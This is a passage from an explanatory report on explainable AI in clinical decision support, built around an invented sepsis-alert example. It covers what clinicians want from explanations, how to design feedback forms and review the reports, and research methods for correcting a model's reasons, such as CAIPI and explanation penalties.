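Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, it matters more for an explanation to be verifiable than faithful. If the software cites a fall in haemoglobin and the doctor confirms it, she has learned something useful even if the model never used that result. But she will use the software again, and if its stated reasons are not its real ones, she will form a false idea of when to trust it. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help users learn what a system can do. A lender also needs faithful explanations for its refusal letters.

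### What users ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto and asked them to imagine an unexpected warning, such as an alarm that a patient's heart was about to stop. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had produced the warning, how certain the model was, how the patient's condition had changed over time, and what they could do next. They did not want explanations based on similar past patients when time was short. They did not expect a model to be right every time, and would accept weak performance if they could see the reason for it. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which is different from improving those decisions.

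Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital had installed the Epic sepsis alert. All six had come to ignore it. They found it late, often wrong, unexplained and unhelpful in deciding what to do next. One emergency physician said that relying on it would put her department three to four hours behind. The software did show how much each factor contributed to the score, but this information was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it.

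Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their trauma display. Most wanted to see the recommended treatment, the probability that the patient would need it, and the patient information used to make the prediction. Yet the clinicians in the later experiment disagreed sharply about recommendations. Some liked having a check on their own decision, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

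The doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted help with choices on which good doctors differ, such as how much fluid to give. When guidelines already required a step, they expected the software only to confirm it. One complained about having to look at options that no reasonable doctor would choose.

Experts in other fields have similar objections. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis (Simkute, 2024), finds that professionals reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their work. It proposes fitting explanations to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. The telecommunications company Orange suggests that a customer service agent may need only two or three key factors behind a recommended offer.

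These requests are a poor guide to what improves decisions. Clinicians repeatedly ask which measurements mattered, but experiments have found little benefit from providing this information. The six clinicians who tried SepsisLab were keen to adopt it, but that does not show they would diagnose sepsis more accurately with it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between a friend who always gives an opinion and one who only points out the strengths and weaknesses of their own ideas, only three preferred the first. Yet in Benk and Miller's experiment, people did no better with the software that resembled the second friend.

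Interviews are more useful for finding out why people ignore a system. A better explanation would not have helped when an alert arrived after the doctor had started treatment.

### Three versions of the same alert

The three alerts below are for the woman on the surgical ward, and all their details are invented. The first is a bare score:

> Sepsis risk: 72% (high)

This can prompt the doctor to see the patient. When she finds a fast pulse and falling blood pressure, she cannot tell whether the software has already used them, so she may treat them as new evidence for its conclusion. If she suspects a bleed, she cannot find out whether the software accounted for that possibility.

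The second adds feature weights, which show how each measurement raised the risk from a baseline of 10%:

> Sepsis risk: 72% (high)
> Lactate +30, heart rate +20, blood pressure +9, age +3

She can now check the data for mistakes, such as a mistyped pulse. She also knows that her own observations are not independent support for the alert. But if she checks all four measurements and finds them correct, she may become more confident in the alert, even though a bleed could have produced the same readings.

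The third gives her something to do:

> This patient may have sepsis, but bleeding could also explain these changes.
> - Since 9 p.m., lactate has risen from 1.8 to 3.6 and systolic blood pressure has fallen from 118 to 94 (open results).
> - There is no haemoglobin result since the operation and no temperature since 9 p.m.
> - A sharp fall in haemoglobin would make bleeding the more likely cause.
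> - This software does not read drain output.
> - After bowel surgery, 25 of the last 100 alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

The doctor can check the drain, take the patient's temperature and order a haemoglobin test. If the drain is full of blood, she calls the surgeon. If the drain is clear, the haemoglobin is steady and the temperature is 39°C, she has a much stronger case for antibiotics than from the alert alone. She does not have to wait for every result, because a patient whose blood pressure is falling may need treatment for bleeding and infection at once.

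This version is much longer. It is also harder to produce, because the developer needs a model that considers bleeding as well as sepsis, and the hospital must have counted its results after bowel surgery. Nobody has tested these three alerts against one another, but Sivaraman and colleagues' findings suggest that the missing results and the mention of bleeding are the lines most likely to make a doctor reconsider. A hospital with room for only two lines might start with those.

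### Before, during and after the decision

Much of what the doctor needs to know is the same for every patient, so she can learn it in training. This includes the software's purpose, its usual accuracy, what its percentages mean and the kinds of patient it often fails on. Training can also use past cases, including some in which the alert was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more when they saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations than when they had no AI support. Those who received a recommendation after making their own decision showed no measurable learning. A hospital could therefore show trainees the evidence first and have them reach their own conclusion.

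On the ward, the first screen should show the recommendation, the most important fact for and against it, and the next check to make. Doctors can open the rest if they have time. Most decisions in intensive care take longer than a minute, and an explanation may be more welcome on a second look. One doctor in Sivaraman and colleagues' study would first treat a patient in the usual way, and think harder about an unusual heart rate only if the patient was not doing well. The software could show the unusual features again at that point.

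The order of information matters when people decide under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues discuss three experiments. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to correct it enough when it was wrong. In another, people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to change it after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the third, people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation before making their own decision. None of the participants were experts in the task.

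In a real emergency, the facts also keep changing. An early recommendation may rest on only a few measurements, while a later one may arrive after the team has acted. Mastrianni and colleagues showed their recommendation at the end of each case, when the clinicians had often made an initial decision, so it served mainly as a check. They also showed a summary of the patient's information that grew as the case unfolded, and some clinicians used it to spot abnormal findings. Neither the recommendation nor the summary slowed the clinicians down.

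Pilots who get a collision warning may have time only to follow the instruction to climb or descend. They must already know from training what the system detects, when it fails and when they may disregard it. The screen can show them the other aircraft, but reading a paragraph of reasons would take attention they need to fly.

The full list of weights, the input data and the ranking of alternatives can wait for the review afterwards. By then, the duty doctor knows whether the woman was bleeding. The doctor can also see that the software had no haemoglobin result, and decide to order one sooner the next time it raises an alert after bowel surgery.

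## What can users report beyond "this output is wrong"?

Users can report which part of a recommendation was at fault, even if the recommendation turned out to be correct. When the duty doctor finds the woman's drain full of blood, she knows that the sepsis alert was probably wrong, that the software had no haemoglobin result since the operation and that it does not read drain output. If the alert offers her only a thumbs-down button, the hospital will learn only that she disagreed. With structured feedback, she can also report what was wrong and why, using fixed categories and optional free text.

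### What a single flag hides

A flag on a sepsis alert could stand for any of the problems in this table, and different people would have to fix them. (The examples are invented.)

| Problem | Example | Who should fix what |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The lactate result came from a damaged sample | The laboratory corrects the result, and the hospital's IT team checks that the correction reaches the software |
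| Wrong conclusion | The patient is bleeding and has no infection | The developer looks for similar errors, and the hospital warns users in the meantime |
| Right conclusion, bad reason | The patient has sepsis, but the alert relied on a fast pulse caused by pain | The developer investigates the model |
| Advice already followed | The doctor gave antibiotics 20 minutes earlier | The IT team makes the alert check recent drug orders |
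| Bad timing | The alert fires while the patient is in the operating theatre | The IT team and the surgeons agree on when to hold it back |
| Wrong person | The alert goes to a doctor who no longer treats the patient | The IT team corrects the list of recipients |
| Unsuitable for this patient | The patient is dying and wants only comfort care | The treating doctor records the decision, and the hospital's clinical lead decides whether to exclude such patients |

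A sepsis alert can be right for a bad reason, such as a fast pulse that was caused by pain. A doctor is unlikely to flag the alert if the patient does have sepsis, and a quality check would count it as a success. But the developer needs to hear about it, because the same model may raise false alarms for other patients whose pulse is fast only because they are in pain. The doctor can report the problem only if the screen shows her why the alert fired. If the listed reasons are not the real ones, her report will send the developer looking for a fault that does not exist.

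A doctor may also flag a correct alert as useless because it arrived after she had already given antibiotics. If the developer counts her flag as a wrong prediction, they may change a part of the model that works.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes faults that a thumbs-down would not distinguish. One alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and fired if the doctors started before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another was meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients, but it relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list rather than the reason for admission. A third fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The first should fire at a better time, the second should use different data, and the third should go to a narrower list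 of recipients.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the organisation. A loan officer who notices that a model counted a debt the applicant has already repaid may have to ask a credit agency to correct its file, because the lender's software correctly processed the data it received.

### Feedback at two hospital groups

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how two large American health systems, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, collected feedback on their alerts. The paper gives the period as 30 months, although its dates run from January 2019 to June 2022, which is 41 months. All the alerts followed fixed rules. The researchers left out predictive models, for which neither health system yet had an equivalent way to collect feedback.

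Each alert displayed smiling, neutral and frowning faces that linked to a comment window. The link automatically recorded the patient and the alert, and the responsible team received the comment by email immediately. Users who overrode an alert could also type a comment in the alert itself. The team received those comments in a daily email and reviewed them every working day.

| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
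|---|---|---|
| Times an alert fired | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
| Comments through the faces | 2,033 | 606 |
| Comments on overrides | 393,444 | 229,826 |

Across both systems, users sent one comment through the faces for about every 18,000 alerts and one override comment for about every 76. At Mass General Brigham, more than half of the 876 different alerts received no comment through the faces, but this does not show that those alerts worked well.

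About two-thirds of the clicks on a face icon at Mass General Brigham came without a comment, and the team did not investigate them. A frown alone did not show whether the user objected to something specific in the alert or disliked the electronic record in general.

The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 comments, half from each channel. In 22%, the user gave a clinical exception or another reason for overriding the alert, such as "Low BPs within normal limits for her". In another 19%, the user reported that the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14%, that it had gone to the wrong person. In 12%, the alert was false because the relevant fact, such as a spoken instruction, was not in a form the software could use. Users expressed appreciation in only 5%.

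Four cases show what the teams changed. In the most dramatic, staff had temporarily set an alert about a dangerous drug interaction under anaesthesia to fire for every adult, so they could more easily take a screenshot for a document. The change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, well before the help desk reported the problem. The team fixed it within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

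Another alert warned anaesthetists that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One user commented that the patient had already received one. The team found that the alert's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol, and after they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. At a small community hospital, an alert kept prompting doctors to assign patients to a "primary team". The hospital did not use such teams, so the administrators agreed to switch the alert off.

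The remaining case involved eight sepsis alerts. Users complained constantly that their patients did not have sepsis and that they could not tell why the alerts had fired. The informatics team decided that the main fault was the missing explanation, and rewrote the alerts to show each patient's risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results. The alerts fired as often as before. Clinicians seemed to think the new versions were better, but the paper gives no measurements of whether they treated patients differently.

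Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not report what share of comments led to a repair. The cases do show that a single specific comment can be enough to prompt one, as with carvedilol. But these faults were in rules that somebody could read and correct, and a machine-learned alert that omits carvedilol may have no list to add the drug to.

### Reasons that explain very little

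Many systems ask users why they are overriding an alert, and the answers are often uninformative. At two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that users selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which gives no clinical reason, from a menu of eleven options. They typed something for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The users probably just wanted to dismiss the alert.

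More detailed answers can still leave the fault unclear. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The reason they chose most often, 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Some may have distrusted the reading, while others may have accepted it but wanted to postpone the decision. "Will review chart" and "will discuss with patient" are just as ambiguous, because they describe the user's next step, not what was wrong with the alert.

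The 98 comments that users typed were more informative. Four common themes could have been menu options: another doctor should decide, the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, the user disagreed with the advice, and the alert disrupted the visit.

### A form for the sepsis alert

A form should therefore have separate questions about what the user did and what was wrong. This one has four short questions and a comment box. The last column shows how the duty doctor might complete it after finding the bleed.

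| Question | Choices | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | Treated for sepsis; investigated first; treated something else; had already started treatment; did nothing further | Treated something else |
| What was wrong? (choose any) | Nothing; wrong, old or missing data; wrong conclusion; right conclusion, bad reason; already done; bad timing; wrong person; unsuitable for this patient; not sure yet | Wrong conclusion; missing data |
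| What did you rely on? (choose any) | Examination; test result; patient or family; colleague; other information outside the record | Examination; test result |
| How serious was it? | No effect; wasted time; could have harmed the patient; did harm the patient | Could have harmed the patient |
| Anything to add? (optional) | Free text | Drain full of blood, haemoglobin down sharply |

The software can fill in the rest: the alert, the model version, the time, the ward, the user, and the data and reasons on her screen. It should save these as they were when the alert fired. If the laboratory corrects the lactate result an hour later, a reviewer who sees only the corrected record won't understand her complaint. The software can also use her orders to suggest an answer to the first question, but she should confirm it, because an order for antibiotics doesn't show which infection she had in mind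 or whether the alert prompted the order.

Only the user can answer the other questions. The answer about evidence gives the reviewer something to check and also helps the developer. If doctors keep overriding alerts because of what they see in surgical drains, the developer learns that the model lacks an input and adjusting how it weighs lactate may not help much.

At three in the morning the doctor may not yet know whether the alert was wrong. Answering "Not sure yet" lets her move on, and the software could show her the form again when the haemoglobin result arrives. The pause option in TREWS serves a similar purpose, but confirming, pausing or dismissing an alert answers only the first question on this form.

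### What certified record systems must collect

American rules already require some of these fields, but only for some kinds of decision support. Under the certification rule HTI-1, developers of certified health record systems must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" tools. A limited set of users must be able to export that feedback in a machine-readable form. Each entry must include at least the tool, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding or modifying the advice as possible actions.

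This feedback duty does not cover machine-learned tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) explains that evidence-based tools follow rules, often from clinical guidelines, while predictive tools use relationships learned from data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023) lists sepsis prediction among the predictive tools. HIMSS's summary of the duty mentions no limit, but the regulation, as published by ONC, applies the duty only to evidence-based tools and covers predictive tools in a separate paragraph. A hospital that replaced a fixed-rule sepsis alert with a machine-learned one would therefore lose the guarantee that its record system could collect and export feedback on the alert.

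In HTI-5, ASTP/ONC proposed only to renumber the provision that sets this duty, and the National Law Review reports that the final rule keeps it for evidence-based tools. Once the rule takes effect, the certification programme will require neither source attributes nor a feedback form for predictive tools. These requirements matter more for predictive tools, because users of a rule-based alert can often look up the rule and find the fault themselves. A hospital that buys a predictive tool could ask for the same export in its contract.

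Even where the duty applies, the regulation doesn't require the export to include the type of fault, the user's evidence or the severity, or require anyone to read the reports. Developers can also largely choose where to put the form, which matters because a busy doctor is more likely to use one that is already on her screen. In the cancer-care record system iKnowMed, according to Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, users click a question-mark icon at the top of the screen and choose the feedback form from a menu. Oracle's *Provide Feedback on a DSI Model Card* describes a questionnaire attached to the tool's model card and says users can also respond when a notification appears during patient care.

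### Twenty flags and a hundred errors

However good the form is, the number of reports does not measure how often the software is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If users flag 10 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flag 10 of the correct ones, there are 20 reports for 100 errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Correct | 10 | 890 | 900 |
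| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A manager who counts each flag as an error will report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. Checking the flags and discarding the mistaken ones lowers the estimate to 1%, which is even less accurate.

The trend can also mislead. If the hospital moves the form from a help menu to the alert itself, users might flag three times as many recommendations of both kinds. The apparent error rate would rise to 6% although the software had not changed. If users later gave up on the software and stopped reporting, the rate would fall and the software would seem to have improved.

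The flagged errors are also unlikely to be typical, because users flag the errors they notice. A wrong recommendation that everyone believed will seldom be flagged. When a patient develops sepsis and no alert fires, users have nothing to flag, so they also need a way to open the form from the patient's record.

Flags are still an efficient way to find faults. A reviewer who examines the 20 flagged recommendations will find 10 errors, while 20 recommendations chosen at random would contain about two. The hospital should use the flags to choose which recommendations to review, and a random audit to measure the error rate.

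### Effort and fear of blame

People report more when it takes less effort. At the two health systems, users left over 200 times as many comments in the override box as through the faces, and Rubins and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the box fit more naturally into their work. The comments left through the faces were more useful, however, because those links were clearly labelled as feedback, whereas clinicians often used the override box to document their decisions.

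Making the form compulsory would produce more answers, but perhaps also more meaningless ones like "Gjgfh". A hospital could instead offer the form whenever a doctor overrides an alert, and after a small random share of accepted alerts. If it asked only about overrides, it would rarely learn of correct recommendations given for bad reasons.

Reading the reports takes effort too. The team at Mass General Brigham spent an average of an hour each working day on override comments, and up to half an hour more on clinical review. Over the dates in the paper, roughly 440 comments came in a day, which left about eight seconds of that hour for each. The team relied on an algorithm designed to find "cranky" comments, since irritation often points to a fault. The team also included two doctors, four senior application coordinators and two data scientists, and Rubins and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals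 with fewer resources may struggle to do the same. Fixed categories would help those hospitals, because software could sort most of the reports before anyone read them.

A doctor may also keep quiet to protect herself. If she had believed the alert, given antibiotics and missed the bleed for two hours, her report would be especially valuable because it would show that a wrong alert had misled someone, but it would also be a written admission with her name on it. A doctor who correctly overrode the alert has much less to fear, so the reports will probably contain too few cases of automation bias. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read her comment may also use it to defend her decision and leave out her doubts.

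Removing names would reduce the fear, but the teams in Boston and Nashville used names to ask users what had happened and to reply to them. A hospital could let only the reviewers see the name, remove it before sharing the report with managers or the developer, and agree not to use reports in staff appraisals. It should be careful about promising complete secrecy, since a court might order it to hand over the reports.

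### From report to reply

The duty doctor submits her form at four in the morning, after calling the surgeon. The form should include a warning that it doesn't send messages to anyone treating the patient. Rubins and colleagues found override comments such as "implant is MRI compatible" that never reached the staff who ran the scanner. The people who wrote them presumably expected somebody to act on them.

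Later that morning, a reviewer sorts the night's reports. He starts with any report of actual or possible harm and any sudden cluster of reports about the same alert, which may mean that someone has just introduced a fault. He opens the woman's record and checks the doctor's account against the saved data. If anything is unclear, he calls the doctor. He must also be willing to conclude that the user was mistaken and the alert was right, as in half of the flags in the example.

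The reviewer then divides the repair between the hospital and the developer. The hospital can act within days, for example by adding a prompt to check haemoglobin when a sepsis alert fires after bowel surgery. It probably cannot change the model, so it sends the developer the saved inputs, the model version and the doctor's answers, without the patient's name. The developer should look for similar cases before changing anything, because a change that prevents this false alarm could make the software miss sepsis in other surgical patients. A fall in the number of alerts also does not prove that a repair has worked. The beta-blocker alert fired 97% less often because the team had corrected a definite error, but a hospital could get the same fall by switching off most of its correct alerts.

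Finally, the reviewer tells the doctor what he found and either what will change and when, or why nothing will change. The teams in Boston and Nashville try to answer everyone who comments, and report that users are often grateful. They did not measure whether a reply makes people more likely to report again, though doctors who never hear back have little reason to keep reporting.

Reviewers can also correct users when they reply to reports. If a doctor keeps flagging alerts for a fault that an update has already removed, the reviewer can see from her reports that she doesn't know about the update and tell her about it.

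## How can a user's correction of the reasons change the system?

A user can correct a system's reasons only if the system shows them, and the correction helps only if those reasons actually produced the recommendation. Suppose a sepsis alert gives as its main reason that the admissions ward ordered the patient's lactate test. When the developer collected the training records, doctors on that ward ordered the test only if they already suspected sepsis, so an order from the ward was a useful clue. The hospital now tests everyone admitted there. A doctor who knows this can see that the alert's reason is bad, even if her patient does have sepsis.

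The explanation may not reflect how the model produced its prediction, so the developer should first check whether the model relies on the ward. He can change the ward in some records and rerun the model to see whether the predicted risk changes.

### Editing the reasons directly

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, let users edit a program's reasons themselves. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It worked in a loop:

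1. The program sorted a message and showed why. It displayed the words it had used, coloured by topic, with stronger evidence in larger type. It also showed the size of each folder, which affected the prediction too.
2. The user changed the reasons. She could add a word to the program's list, delete one, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less.
3. The program sorted the messages again at once, and marked every prediction that had changed.
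4. If the results got worse, she could undo as many changes as she liked.

The program estimated how typical a word was of hockey by counting it in messages already in the hockey folder. Dragging a bar added imaginary occurrences to that count. If "goalie" accounted for 10 of the 100 words counted, its probability was 10%. A drag that added 20 imaginary occurrences would make it 30 of 120, or 25%.

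Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the program as accurate as possible. It started with only ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version, which let them edit the reasons, and the other 37 could only put messages in the right folder. On average, the editors made about 61 changes to the words and sorted 47 messages, while the others sorted 182. The editors' programs scored 0.85 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, compared with 0.77 for the others. The editors also did better on a test of how the program worked, scoring 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4. But they scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the questions about folder size, although the screen showed it, and people can't correct a reason they have overlooked.

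The accuracy comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of editing. The program considered only ten words unless a user added more, which only the editors could do. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the sorted messages, the people who had only sorted messages reached 0.94 and the editors 0.87. The recalculation ignored the editors' changes to the words, so it mainly shows that 182 sorted messages train the program better than 47. A hospital can't confirm 182 extra sepsis cases in half an hour, which makes editing more attractive there. But editing may also be harder there, because most people know that "goalie" belongs to hockey, and EluciDebug used a model simple enough for it to show its reasons accurately.

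### Turning a correction into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, propose a method for models that nobody can edit by hand. Their algorithm, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a case whose correct answer is not yet known, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. Show the user the model's prediction and an explanation, which in their experiments came from LIME.
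3. If the prediction is wrong, ask for the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, ask which of the stated reasons are irrelevant.
4. For each irrelevant reason, make copies of the case that change that feature and keep the answer.
5. Add the case and the copies to the training data, retrain the model, and start again.

Suppose the training data contain 100 patients whose lactate test came from the admissions ward and 100 whose test came from the surgical ward. The developer copies every record and swaps the ward, but leaves everything else unchanged, including whether the patient had sepsis. Each ward then has 200 records with the same number of sepsis cases, which removes the false link between ward and sepsis.

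| Ward that ordered the test | Sepsis in the original records | Sepsis after adding the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Surgical | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

After the change, a model can no longer do well using only the ward, which is now uninformative on its own, so it has to use the other measurements.

The developer had to copy all 200 records to get this result, because a few extra copies of the record for the doctor's patient would hardly have changed the model. But the doctor objected only to the reason for one patient's alert, and he has applied her objection to everyone.

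Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing. In the training pictures, the shade of a small patch in one corner revealed the type of garment, while in the test pictures the shade was random. Without corrections, the model identified 97.8% of the training pictures but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%. A program that never made mistakes supplied the corrections, so these figures show what the method can do with perfect users.

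Real users first have to notice the bad reason. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a training session. All three had the same predictions, and the last two predictions in each were correct. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the right rule. That rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they did not. The result is encouraging, but the students knew the rule and the pictures had only nine squares. A longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), advises hiding explanations until the model has had some training, because its first attempts may draw the user's attention to the wrong things.

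### Penalising the wrong reason

Developers can also leave the records alone and change what the model aims for in training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Training looks for the model with the lowest total loss, *L*:

$$L = E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 W$$

$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \qquad R = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2} \qquad W = \sum_i \theta_i^{2}$$

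The first part, *E*, measures wrong answers. The second, *R*, measures wrong reasons, and the third, *W*, is a standard term that keeps the model's weights small. The other symbols mean:

- The sums run over every case *n*, every possible answer *k* (here sepsis or no sepsis) and every feature *d*.
- *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the right answer for case *n*, and 0 otherwise. *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that answer.
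- *x*ₙ𝒹 is the value of feature *d* in case *n*. *g*ₙ𝒹 is the rate at which the model's output, taken as the sum of log *ŷ*ₙₖ over all the answers, changes as that value changes.
- *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if someone has marked feature *d* as irrelevant in case *n*, and 0 otherwise, so the penalty ignores unmarked features.
- *θ*ᵢ is one of the model's weights, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the last two parts count.

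Suppose the sepsis model starts from a score of −2, adds one weight if lactate is high and another if the admissions ward ordered the test, and converts the total into a probability. The table shows one patient who has sepsis, high lactate and a test ordered by the admissions ward, with *λ*₁ set to 1 and the third part of the formula left out. For this model, *g* for the ward equals the ward's weight times (1 − 2 × the probability of sepsis).

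| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on lactate | 1 | 2.8 |
| Weight on ward | 2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of sepsis | 73% | 73% |
| Loss from the answer | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Penalty for using the ward | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Probability if the surgical ward had ordered the test | 27% | 69% |

Both versions give this patient the same risk, so checking their accuracy on her record could not distinguish them. The penalty is much lower for the second version, in which the ward has little effect on the predicted risk.

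Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade matched the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right. Penalising use of the squares raised accuracy to about 96%, roughly what the same kind of network achieves when the images have no squares.

The hard part is choosing *λ*₁. Developers normally pick the setting that scores best on held-back records, but if those records contain the same false link, the model that relies on it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. If *λ*₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

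The method may need few corrections. In a small test with coloured squares, Ross and colleagues could make a model switch from one rule to another by marking only 50 examples (0.2% of the data), provided that every training batch included some of them.

### Does the system change, or only its explanation?

Correcting a model's reasons often improves its performance when a false clue no longer predicts the right answer, but sometimes reduces it while the clue still does. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) extended this kind of correction to deep networks and scientific data. According to the trade report *Trust in AI but not blindly*, one network detected plant disease very accurately but used parts of the data that plant experts considered irrelevant. After correction it relied on sensible evidence, and its detection rate fell slightly, as expected,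 because the false clue had been helping.

Penalties did less well in the most thorough recent comparison. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a false clue, which was a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on pictures where the clue was random. Extra training pictures that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while penalties on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points. The penalties did, however, increase the share of the explanation that fell on the garment by up to 14 points.

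The gains were largest when the clue was strong and easy to separate from the garment. They were smaller for the tint, which nobody can cut out of a picture, and there was no worthwhile gain when the training pictures contained no false clue. These results may be optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its score on the pictures with random clues. A developer who does not yet know about a false clue would not have such pictures.

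In one case, a combination of methods made the network rely less on the coloured square, but the explanation shifted towards the garment even more than the network's behaviour did, so it looked better while describing the network less accurately. In the sepsis alert, "admissions ward" could similarly disappear from the doctor's screen while the ward still influences the risk estimate. She would be worse off than before, because she could no longer see the fault and report it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a related weakness in existing methods, which train on fragile explanations and so receive an unreliable signal.

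Measuring the behaviour itself is safer. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) did this with an image classifier that had learned a false link to a meaningless patch. Adding the patch changed 33.5% of the classifier's predictions. After the classifier was trained on relevant counterexamples, the patch changed about 10%, and accuracy on pictures of cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The correction clearly reduced the patch's effect but did not eliminate it, since the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in a matching model without the false link.

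All these tests except the plant study used false clues that the researchers had added or already knew about. They give good reason to think that gains can hold outside the training data, but only for clues that someone has identified.

### Learning from written critiques

Language models can learn from criticism written in plain language. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, gave it a written critique, and let it try again. Ordinary training on both attempts made the second answer better but barely improved the first. But a doctor wants good advice the first time, without having to correct it.

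Two other methods did improve first answers. One trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, and the other trains it to predict the critique. Both beat standard training on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. But Song and colleagues rewarded better answers, so the results do not show that the model's stated reasons became more faithful. A critic who can mark a puzzle also has an easier job than a doctor on a night shift who must judge whether the ward should affect the recommendation.

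### When the user is wrong

The doctor may be mistaken about the ward. Patients on the admissions ward may really have more sepsis, because they arrive with untreated infections. A reviewer can check by comparing patients on the two wards who had similar lactate, pulse and temperature, using only records from after the hospital began testing everyone. If 20% of them have sepsis on both wards, she is right. If 30% have it on the admissions ward and 15% on the other, the ward helps predict sepsis, and removing it would make the alert less accurate. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize the use of a feature rather than delete it, partly because people's markings can be imprecise.

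A correction can also be right but too weak. A doctor who read the pneumonia model described earlier might have marked asthma as irrelevant. The model would then have stopped lowering the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but it still would not have raised it.

Users may also disagree with one another. Kulesza and colleagues hold that a program should always honour its user's feedback, since people stop giving feedback when a system seems to ignore it. This is sensible when the program handles only one person's email, but in a hospital, one doctor's correction would change her colleagues' alerts, and the next doctor might change them back. *Talking Back* (2025) describes Frank, a system that challenges a user whose new example seems to contradict an earlier one. The paper also suggests letting the user explain the difference. Such an explanation could reveal that two doctors disagree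 because one ward tests every patient and the other does not. But the challenge could also lead a doctor to drop a correct objection.

### The ward comes back

If the developer deletes the ward from the data, the model can still learn the same false link from the names of the doctors who ordered the tests. If the admissions ward's ten doctors seldom work anywhere else, their names identify the ward almost perfectly. The model might also spread the link over the bed number, the time of the test and the laboratory machine, and then no single reason would be large enough to appear on the doctor's screen.

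Ross and colleagues found that real data often contain this sort of duplication. They trained a model, then trained another with a penalty for using the features the first had used most, and repeated the process. Several of the resulting models were similarly accurate but used different features. With the handwritten digits, some of the last models used the grey squares again.

The developer could penalise every feature that reveals the ward, but some of those features may be medically relevant. The time of a test, for example, helps show how quickly lactate is rising. He therefore needs to test the whole model on patients for whom the ward no longer predicts sepsis, whichever features he penalises.

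### From a correction to a new version

The software could help the doctor with her own patient without a new model, by showing her that the risk would be 27% instead of 73% if the surgical ward had ordered the test. She would know at once how much of the alert to discount, and nobody else's alerts would change.

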